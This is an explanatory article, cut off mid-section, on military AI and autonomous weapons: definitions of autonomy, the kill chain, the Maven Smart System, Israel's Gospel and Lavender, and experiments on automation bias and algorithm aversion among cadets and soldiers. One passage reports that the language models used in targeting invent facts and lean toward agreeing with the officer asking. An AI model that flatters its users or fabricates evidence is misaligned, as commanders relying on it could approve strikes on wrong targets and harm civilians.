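# Artificial Intelligence, Robots and Autonomous Systems in Networked and Hybrid Warfare

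## What do military AI, autonomy, networked warfare and hybrid warfare mean?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise need human perception, judgement or language, such as picking out a vehicle in an aerial photograph or summarising a day of intelligence reports. Some of it runs on uncrewed systems, meaning aircraft, vehicles and vessels with no one aboard, and some runs in headquarters on data from satellites, radars and other units, sent over military and civilian networks. Hybrid warfare is the use of military force together with sabotage, cyber operations, disinformation and economic pressure. The term comes from a separate literature on how states and armed groups mix their methods.

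Navies were the first to let a machine run a whole engagement. The US Navy's Phalanx, in service since 1980, is a radar-guided gun that can detect an incoming missile and fire at it automatically, because a crew would have only seconds to react. From the early 1990s Israel's Harpy drone could search for enemy radars and attack them. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used software to label objects in drone video. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both sides came to use cheap drones in very large numbers, some with AI on board. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command in the autumn of 2026 and that an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it two months later.

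### Artificial intelligence

Most current AI is built with machine learning. In ordinary programming, an engineer writes the rule, such as sounding an alarm when an object on the radar approaches faster than a certain speed. In machine learning, engineers give a program many labelled examples, such as photographs with and without tanks, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The finished model then gives each new photograph a score estimating whether it shows a tank, and this estimate can be wrong. The model tends to do worse on scenes unlike its examples, such as a snowy landscape or a type of tank the examples didn't include. A large language model (LLM) is trained similarly on very large amounts of text, and it answers, summarises and plans in words.

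A weapon that chooses its own targets need not use AI and can be technically rudimentary, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Existing air defences with automatic modes, for example, generally run on simple fixed rules. Conversely, a very capable language model that sorts intercepted messages may not control any weapon.

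### Automation, remote control and autonomy

A person pilots a remotely controlled drone from a distance. An automated drone carries out a fixed routine, as an autopilot does when it holds a set height. An autonomous drone responds more to its circumstances. ICRC (2019) describes autonomous robotic systems as ones that operate without human intervention, based on interaction with their environment. A drone that plots a new route around a storm is autonomous in this sense. The difference between automation and autonomy is one of degree, since a program also produces the new route.

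Autonomy belongs to particular functions of a drone, such as navigation, target recognition and engagement (the use of force), rather than to the drone as a whole. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine sent small quadcopters against airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. Navigation was largely autonomous, since the drones could correct their flight path after losing the pilot's signal. Target recognition was partly autonomous, as the drones had onboard software to identify and prioritise targets. Human operators still chose the final target groups on their screens.

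### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The two most influential definitions are both close to this. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which governs such weapons in the American forces, covers any weapon system that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than all tanks of a given model.

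The ICRC's definition also covers weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, but it specifies how this happens. After activation, sensor readings trigger a strike when they match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape and heat signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where, which the ICRC considers the central problem. The definition excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigation or in locking on to a target that someone has already defined. It also excludes decision-support systems, which analyse data and propose targets or plans while a person decides.

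The two definitions could lead to different classifications of the sensor-fused munition, which uses its own sensors to detect vehicles beneath it and fires at them. If a commander launched one at a particular column of tanks, an American lawyer could argue that it was semi-autonomous because the commander had selected a specific target group and the munition only worked out the aim and timing. The ICRC names sensor-fused munitions among the existing weapons that fit its description of an autonomous weapon. Mines are a simpler case but reveal less about how the definitions differ, because the ICRC counts them as autonomous weapons while the American directive excludes them from its scope without specifying whether they meet its definition.

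The scope of a target group matters in practice. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks in the area, it is doubtful that they are still attacking the group the commander selected, and the directive does not settle the question.

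Classification is also difficult because the same machine can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how its owner operates it. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out an entire mission under supervision, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each target. The directive partly addresses this by requiring the same senior approval for a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as for an autonomous one, unless its intended use falls under an exemption, such as the one for local defence against incoming attacks.

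These American definitions may change. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 requires the Pentagon to update the directive, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives early September as the deadline. States negotiating a possible treaty have not agreed on a definition.

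### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses another vocabulary, in which the "loop" is the cycle of decisions that leads to an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, matches its three phrases to the Pentagon's categories:

| Phrase | What the person does | American category | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Selects or approves each target or target group | Semi-autonomous | A guided missile fired at a chosen aircraft |
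| Human on the loop | Watches, and can interrupt | Operator-supervised autonomous | A ship's automatic gun with a crew member able to stop it |
| Human out of the loop | Has no part after launch | Autonomous | A drone that searches an area and attacks what it finds |

The top row even includes "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves after launch but count as semi-autonomous because a person picked the target beforehand. For the middle row, the directive classes operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, while the primer contrasts the two. The phrases describe a way of operating as much as a piece of equipment. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a legal scholar's remark that a single system can work with a human in, on or out of the loop, as the operator prefers.

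American policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people think it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, notes that the phrase never appears in Defense Department policy. The department's directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a person can meet that standard by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. Many critics want a stricter test, meaningful human control, under which people must understand, foresee and be able to limit what a weapon does. That term is disputed too, and treaty drafters would have to decide much of what "meaningful" requires, just as commanders decide much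 of what counts as "appropriate".

### The kill chain

Military planners divide an attack into six steps, called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For example, an army might be looking for a truck-mounted rocket launcher that has been firing on a town from somewhere in a forest.

To find the launcher, a satellite and two drones photograph several hundred square kilometres. An image-recognition model marks forty shapes that might be launchers, so an analyst checks forty pictures instead of thousands. To fix it, the staff need a firm identification and an exact position. Software can help by matching one of the shapes with a radio signal that a listening post picked up nearby. When the launcher drives off, a tracking program follows it from one video frame to the next and tries to find it again each time it comes out from under the trees, when it is easy to confuse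 with a timber lorry.

The target step is the decision whether to attack, and with what. A decision-support system can list the weapons within range, rank the launcher against other targets and estimate how many people are in a nearby farmhouse. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the US military, is software of this kind. The commander approves a strike by an attack drone. In the engage step, the drone flies towards the launcher. When jamming cuts its radio link, terminal guidance, software that steers it through the last part of the flight, keeps it on the vehicle that the operator marked. Finally, another drone films the site, a model compares images from before and after, and the staff assess whether the strike worked.

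Errors early in the chain carry through to later steps. If the model misidentifies a timber lorry as a launcher and the analyst agrees, the later software will accurately guide the weapon to the lorry.

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, constrains the target step most, through three basic rules. Distinction requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives (roughly, objects whose destruction brings a definite military advantage), and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm, and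 to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

In the invented strike, the commander knows about the farmhouse and can wait until the launcher has moved away from it. With an autonomous weapon, the commander has to judge whether a strike would be lawful before activating the weapon. The ICRC argues that whoever activates one must ensure beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and time in which it is active. A commander who released such a weapon over the forest for six hours would have to answer for a strike on anything there that resembled a launcher to the sensors. The ICRC concludes that commanders can make this legal assessment only if there are strict limits on targets, place and duration. The American directive is less restrictive, though it also requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's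 intentions.

### Networked warfare

The drones, listening post and headquarters in this example may belong to different units or services, and the strike depends on them sharing data quickly. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka set out a theory of such sharing in a January 1998 article on what they called network-centric warfare. Traditionally, a ship or battalion acts on what its own sensors detect and on orders from above. Cebrowski and Garstka argued that if all units share one nearly current picture of the battlefield, they can coordinate among themselves, and commanders no longer have to pause between operations to gather information.

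The plainest example of the principle, from Sinex, is a ship that fires at a missile using another ship's radar readings. Much else about the concept was vague. Sinex describes a study of it at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in 1997 and 1998, and lists questions that the concept's advocates had left open, such as whether everyone would join one network or many networks would link up as needed.

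In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, T. X. Hammes, a colonel in the US Marines, objected to the article's reasoning. By Hammes's account, Cebrowski and Garstka used studies of business firms to support their expectation that networks would give their owner such dominance that enemies would have to submit. A company that is losing money can leave the market, but an enemy facing defeat may fight on by other means. The long insurgencies in Iraq and Afghanistan after 2001 support Hammes on this point, though they do not show that sharing radar data is a bad idea.

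The present American version aims to connect any sensor to any suitable weapon, whichever service owns them. The Pentagon has pursued it under the name Joint All-Domain Command and Control, later adding "Combined" to bring in allies. It uses AI because the sensors produce far more data than a staff can read. Leonhard, also writing for the Johns Hopkins laboratory, had earlier criticised a habit of prizing speed "at the expense of understanding". That criticism applies here too, because a faster network also delivers wrong identifications sooner.

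Networks also give the enemy something to attack. Electronic warfare (the jamming, deception or interception of radio, radar and navigation signals) can cut a drone off from its pilot and a headquarters from its sensors. One of the main military arguments for autonomy is that a weapon that needs no link can keep operating when the link fails. Networking and autonomy are therefore partly substitutes, although forces buy both. They may also merge. Just Security suggests that autonomy could come to reside in a network of connected platforms more than in any single weapon, which would make definitions written for individual weapons harder to apply.

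### Hybrid warfare

Frank Hoffman, an American defence analyst, made the term hybrid warfare widely known in *Conflict in the 21st Century* (2007). He used it to mean one adversary combining conventional weapons, guerrilla tactics, terrorism and crime in the same war. The leading example was Hezbollah, a militia that fought from villages in its 2006 war with Israel but also hit an Israeli warship with an anti-ship missile.

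After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, officials and journalists in Europe broadened the term "hybrid warfare". It now commonly covers cyber operations, disinformation, sabotage and economic pressure, often without open fighting. In this newer sense a state can wage hybrid warfare while formally at peace, whereas Hoffman used the term for a way of fighting a war, as in Hezbollah's campaign.

Critics reply that the term has become too broad to be useful. Damien Van Puyvelde, a scholar of intelligence and security, argued in *NATO Review* in 2015 that any threat can be called hybrid as long as it is not limited to a single form of warfare, and that a label covering nearly everything confuses more than it explains. States have also combined armies with propaganda, subversion and blockade for centuries. These are strong objections to treating hybrid warfare as a new kind of war. The term is more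 useful for describing coordination, where one government directs several kinds of pressure towards one aim. An event then counts as hybrid warfare only if someone planned it as part of a wider campaign. That requires evidence, because a drone over an airport may belong to a hobbyist and a ship's anchor may break a seabed cable by accident.

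## How does AI turn sensor data into targets?

The Maven Smart System is the best-documented software for this work. It covers most of the kill chain in one program, from collecting data and marking possible targets on a map to suggesting a weapon, passing on the order to fire and storing pictures of the result. It is a decision-support system, so a person still approves each target. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that all US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations, use it, and that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

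### From drone footage to targeting

The Maven Smart System is the main product of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started because American drones filmed far more than analysts could watch. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote the book *Project Maven* (2026), describes in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) how five people stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. Satellites added to the backlog. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a day of the company's images.

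*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts that special forces in Somalia found Maven's first models useless and disconnected them. The models later gave operators some help. During one raid, a model detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human viewer had missed, yet more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, adds that the software labelled clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan, mistook trees for people. The review also describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team ran the same video through Maven, it detected the shepherd in under a second.

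Those models only labelled what was on the screen. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, wanted a digital map on which an officer could click a dot, get the target's coordinates and attack it. He hoped Google would build this map, but Google did not renew its contract after employees protested in 2018, and Palantir built it instead. In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing Palantir's map for targeting.

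Maven's large-scale use began with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The models at first performed poorly with snow and with tanks, so engineers collected more satellite images, including some of the long Russian column heading for Kyiv, and retrained the models overnight. By May the corps was regularly sending Ukraine "points of interest", a phrase chosen to avoid the word "targets" and the implication that the United States had entered the war. Kraus writes that the corps sent 267 on the busiest day.

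### From detection to strike

In 2024, Maven drew on 179 data sources at Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East. Such sources include drone video, satellite photographs, ground radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Synthetic-aperture radar, which builds an image from radar echoes, works at night and through cloud. Many of these sensors store data in their own formats, so the software has to convert all the data before putting it on one map. Automating this conversion may account for much of the time saved. Cukor told an interviewer in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it.

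Computer-vision models then search the images. They classify the objects they find and give each detection a confidence score, as Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes. For any such detector, someone has to choose the score above which an object appears on the analyst's screen. A lower threshold catches more rocket launchers but also more timber lorries mistaken for them. Software can also compare new images with old ones and flag changes, such as vehicles gathering at a previously empty depot. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, counts change detection and continuous object tracking as the two proven uses of computer vision. Pierson is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has produced Maven's vision models.

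The map shows the results together. If a radar echo, a radio signal and a shape in a satellite photograph coincide in place and time, they give an analyst better evidence than any one of them alone. Yellow outlines mark possible targets. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones such as hospitals and schools, but a school is outlined only if somebody has entered it in the database.

An analyst next reviews the yellow boxes and accepts or rejects the labels. The software then sends a strike request through the chain of command for approval. CSIS describes validation as quick and straightforward. That speed is part of the appeal, but it also makes it easy for analysts to look less closely. Kraus quotes an officer who said "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the model in quick succession.

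To match a target with a weapon, a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft, missiles or guns within reach, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. In March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference that in Iran, Maven had also generated courses of action that specified the direction of attack and the munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. In a demonstration, Stanley described selecting a target as "Left click, right click, left click," and the user can order the strike from the same screen.

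After a strike, a drone or satellite takes images of the site, and staff store their damage assessment in the system. The assessment can establish that the weapon destroyed the chosen building, but it is much weaker evidence that the commander chose the right one, because images of rubble reveal little about who was using the building the day before.

### What large language models add

Maven later added LLMs, which help with analysis and planning rather than identifying objects in images. Manson reports that they sped up the processes leading to a decision in the Iran war. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that an LLM can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models. It can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and draft possible courses of action. For instance, an officer could ask in plain English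 which launchers had moved north since Monday and get a paragraph in reply.

Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, also lists tools for asking questions about uploaded documents and for building assistants that draw on an organisation's data. Another tool helps staff handle requests to share intelligence with allies, a process that disclosure rules normally slow down. Tools like these can shorten the time to a strike without any model choosing a target.

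The errors are also different. An analyst can check a yellow box by looking at the picture inside it, but checking a summary of 300 intelligence reports means reading many of them, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Manson also mentions that such models invent facts and tend to agree with the person asking. If a commander asks for evidence that a warehouse holds missiles, a model with that tendency may give too much weight to evidence that supports the idea.

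Accounts differ on which AI models American forces used in Iran, and for what. CSIS describes Anthropic's Claude as the model that provides Maven's language functions and cites reports of its use in the war. Common Dreams quotes Stanley's sworn statement to a federal court that a version of xAI's Grok had "enabled" American forces to hit 2,000 separate targets with more than 2,000 munitions in four days. American forces may have used both models. "Enabled" could cover anything from ranking targets to summarising reports, so the statement is poor evidence of how much Grok contributed. Since the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic, Maven has used models from xAI and OpenAI as well as some with downloadable weights, according to an October 2026 interview with Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar.

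### The evidence on speed

Most published figures come from people who built, bought or commanded the system. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the 18th Airborne Corps and its Scarlet Dragon exercises, is the most detailed account. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* has one of the more modest figures.

| Claim | Origin |
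|---|---|
| About 20 people matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 | Probasco, based on unattributed interviews and one exercise the research team attended |
| Computer vision made targeting about ten times faster, and LLMs made it five times faster again | Manson's book; the fivefold figure is from an anonymous NGA official |
| An officer could decide on 80 targets an hour instead of 30 | A senior targeting officer's estimate, which Manson reported in 2024 |
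| Analysts sorted 40% more imagery in a year | The NGA's director at the time, in Defense Daily |
| The number of users doubled every six months for more than two years | Palantir, the vendor |
| US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war | US Central Command |

In Scarlet Dragon, soldiers rehearsed the whole sequence, from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Probasco compares their performance with that of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, widely regarded as the most efficient in American history. The exercise was easier than a war because the practice targets had no civilians nearby and nobody was trying to disguise them. Satellites, networks and guided weapons also improved in the two decades between the two cells, so AI can't account for the entire difference. Even so, a hundredfold cut in staff is large enough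 that some of the gain is probably real.

The gains look smaller for narrower tasks. Going from 30 decisions an hour to 80 is a 2.7-fold increase, which cuts the time for each decision from two minutes to 45 seconds. The 40% increase covers only the volume of images analysts processed, while the tenfold and fivefold figures cover the whole process. *Point, click, destroy* reports the official's view that the United States can now identify and hit 5,000 targets a day, but Central Command struck roughly 6,000 in the first ten days in Iran, or about 600 a day. The supply of aircraft, munitions and targets worth hitting probably limits the number of strikes more than the software does.

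The first day's 1,000 targets are also hard to credit to AI alone, although CSIS calls the number a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Staff can prepare opening-day strikes on fixed sites, such as air bases and radar sites, months ahead. AI should help more with mobile launchers and other targets that nobody had listed in advance, but the published totals do not separate the two kinds. Central Command's count had reached 7,800 by late March 2026. Its commander has said that AI cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

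None of these numbers measures whether the targets were chosen correctly. A misidentified building counts as a target struck, just as a missile launcher does. The White House said all the targets in Iran were legitimate military targets, while *The New York Times* and others published evidence of destroyed civilian facilities, and critics blamed overreliance on AI. The tempo figures cannot settle that dispute or explain individual cases such as the strike on a school in Minab.

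### How often the software is right

The best-known recognition figures are from February 2024, when Manson reported in Bloomberg that human analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time. Maven was correct about 60% of the time, and under 30% in bad conditions. The test method was not published, so it is unclear how difficult the images were. The figures are also nearly three years old, and vision models have improved since.

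Manson's 2026 book gives further figures, also for earlier versions. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed.

These drops occurred because the training images didn't include everything the models encountered. For example, models trained on intact tanks had no examples of a Russian tank with its turret blown off. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and for Ukraine the team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen. Retraining helps. Soldiers told Probasco that they noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather changed, and the developers quickly improved it.

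Pierson is more optimistic, arguing that the technology is mature and that institutions are holding it back. That claim is easier to accept for surveillance than for attack, even on Pierson's own account. An analyst watching a border often needs to know only that an object is a tank, but a targeting officer may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90, because the difference can affect whether a strike is legal and how much it risks escalation. Images labelled in that much detail are scarce, and they go out of date when the enemy modifies its vehicles or uses decoys. Pierson therefore wants the Pentagon to buy models that it can keep retraining, and criticises approval procedures that prevent a model from being updated once it passes.

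### Why most alerts can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when real targets are rare. Suppose software scans 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. If it detects 90% of the real targets and wrongly flags 5% of everything else, it produces 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones.

- Of the 100 real targets, it flags 90 and misses 10.
- Of the 9,900 other objects, it flags 5%, or 495.
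- The analyst therefore sees 585 alerts, of which 90 are real, or about 15%.

Someone who heard that the detector was "90% accurate" might expect nine alerts in ten to be right. The figure that matters to the person approving a strike is a different one, the share of alerts that are real, which statisticians call precision. If *p* is the share of real targets among all the objects, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

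precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Changing one condition at a time shows what precision depends on:

| Case | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Detection falls to 60% | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| False alarms fall to 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1,000 of the 10,000 objects are real targets | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| A second, independent sensor with the same rates must agree | 81 | about 25 | 77% |

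In the fourth case, the software is just as accurate as before and only the surroundings differ. The same model can therefore be useful against an armoured column on a road and nearly useless in a city where one vehicle in a thousand is military. The last case gives the statistical argument for combining sensors, which assumes that their errors are independent. A decoy with a painted hull and a heater inside may fool both a camera and a heat sensor, in which case the second sensor adds little.

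Human review can filter out many of the false alerts. If a reviewer judged the 585 alerts with 84% accuracy for both real and false ones, about 76 real targets and 79 false ones would get through. Roughly half of the approved targets would still be wrong, so in this example a commander would need more checks before attacking. The result would be worse if the reviewer tended to trust the machine. Researchers have studied this tendency, called automation bias, in experiments.

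### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel's use of AI in Gaza is the most disputed case of AI-assisted targeting. Most public information about it comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, whose reports in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* in November 2023 and April 2024 drew on unnamed intelligence officers. The reports describe a system called the Gospel, which recommended buildings and other structures to attack, and another called Lavender, which marked people.

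In November 2023, the Israeli military described the Gospel on its website as a system for extracting intelligence automatically and recommending targets to an analyst. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said in a 2023 interview that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 fighting the new system produced 100 in a day. Like the American figures, these don't show how many of the targets were correct.

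By Abraham's account, Lavender gave nearly every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, based on signs such as being in a messaging group with a known militant or changing phones often. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90% had links to Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the lists. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

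The 10% error rate applies only to the people the system marked, unlike the 5% false-alarm rate in the earlier example, which applied to everyone scanned. Among 37,000 marked people, it would mean about 3,700 mistakes. Abraham's sources said that those wrongly marked included police officers, relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name. The sample was checked for links to Hamas, which is a looser standard than being a fighter whom an army may lawfully attack.

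The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it complies with international law and Israeli directives. Pierson likewise describes Israel's computer vision as a first layer of sensing that leaves validation to humans, but this description concerns images and would not cover a system that scores people.

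The two sides agree that software assembled information about suspected militants and that a person approved the strikes. They disagree about how thorough the approval was. If each review took about 20 seconds, as the officers say, it could not have tested Lavender's main conclusion, that the target belonged to an armed group. A reviewer can see in a few seconds whether a yellow box contains a tank, but a photograph does not show membership of an armed group, and confirming it requires checking the phone records and reports behind the score.

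### Ukraine's battle-management software

Ukraine's counterpart to Maven's map is Delta, which grew out of work by volunteers. It combines drone video, satellite images and reports from soldiers and civilians, so that units across the front see the same enemy positions. A separate program, GIS Arta, matches reported targets with nearby guns. At first, both relied mainly on people to spot and enter targets. Ukraine's defence ministry has since added an AI tool called Avengers, which looks for vehicles in drone video. The ministry says it finds about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. These are detections, so the same tank may be counted several times.

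## Do people really check what the machine proposes?

The person who approves the targets that software proposes can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, while algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject the output even when the evidence favours it. Automation bias leads to errors of commission, such as approving a strike on a timber lorry because the software labelled it a launcher, and errors of omission, such as overlooking an ambulance because the software drew no box around it.

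Deferring to machines and rejecting their output have both contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, after the American Patriot air-defence system misidentified aircraft and its crews followed a practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

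The same conditions can lead people to accept a machine's recommendation or resist it. Under time pressure, accepting is the fastest way to finish, but a frightened crew may also cling to its first impression. When an output is opaque, such as a score without reasons, the reviewer has nothing to test and can only accept or reject it. A heavy workload mostly favours acceptance because, as Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* points out, people who use software to save mental effort are also tempted to hand over their judgement. People may also check more reliable software less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy.

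### Experiments with the public and with cadets

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own military's aircraft from an adversary's by shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was well tested or still in training, and whether the advice was right.

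Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People followed a well-tested human adviser most often, but if the adviser was still in training, they preferred the AI.

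These rates count all changed answers, including any that corrected a mistake. Participants also got only about 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so taking advice was often sensible.

The 2026 study comes closer to measuring errors. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Of the 529 cadets invited from a compulsory course, 236 completed the task. The comparison group was 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The researchers calculated error rates only from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

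| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was right, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most informative. Its 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap. The adjustment includes the practice score, which suggests that cadets' greater skill at recognising aircraft does not explain the whole gap, although five rounds are a crude test. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the young public sample barely distinguished between them. Wrong advice still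 misled the cadets about one time in twelve, even though the evidence was on the screen.

Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias. But their analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, so the cadet had no reason to switch. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44% of them. That gives about 519 rounds with advice, and the analysis has 516. Many of the cadets counted as averse had probably been right from the start.

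The study has other limits. The cadets were volunteers who earned a small course bonus, and they had not yet served as officers. The public sample had done the task three years earlier, when AI tools were less familiar. The design could not detect errors of omission. It also could not establish whether West Point had made the cadets more careful through training or had selected careful people.

### Experiments with serving personnel

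For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI targeting tool and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference.

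This is the best evidence so far against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes. Shereshevsky warns that it is a single study with clear limitations. The participants judged simulated strikes, and people may be more careful when they know researchers will read their answers.

Being reluctant to approve targets is also different from being able to spot mistakes. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong. A wary reviewer refuses 300, made up of 30% of the right targets and 30% of the wrong ones. That leaves 630 right targets and 70 wrong ones, so 10% of the approved targets are still wrong. Another reviewer refuses only 90, of which 60 are wrong and 30 are right. That leaves 910 approved targets, of which 40, or about 4%, are wrong.

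In October 2023, Lushenko (2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*) asked senior officers at two American war colleges how much they would trust hypothetical AI systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes. The survey measured stated trust rather than actual checking, and an officer who reports moderate trust may still approve a system's proposal quickly when busy.

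*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by the Australian team of Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, compared decisions made with and without AI, which is closer to what commanders need to know. Participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled objects on the screen. The labels made no significant difference in fairly simple scenes where people trusted their own eyes. This reassuring result may not carry over to targeting staff, who often work from a database entry or a summary without a direct view of the scene.

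### One target every 86 seconds

The 1,000 targets that American forces struck on the first day of the Iran war allow a rough calculation of review time. If *n* reviewers work in parallel for a period *T* and share *N* targets equally, each target gets

time per target = *nT* / *N*.

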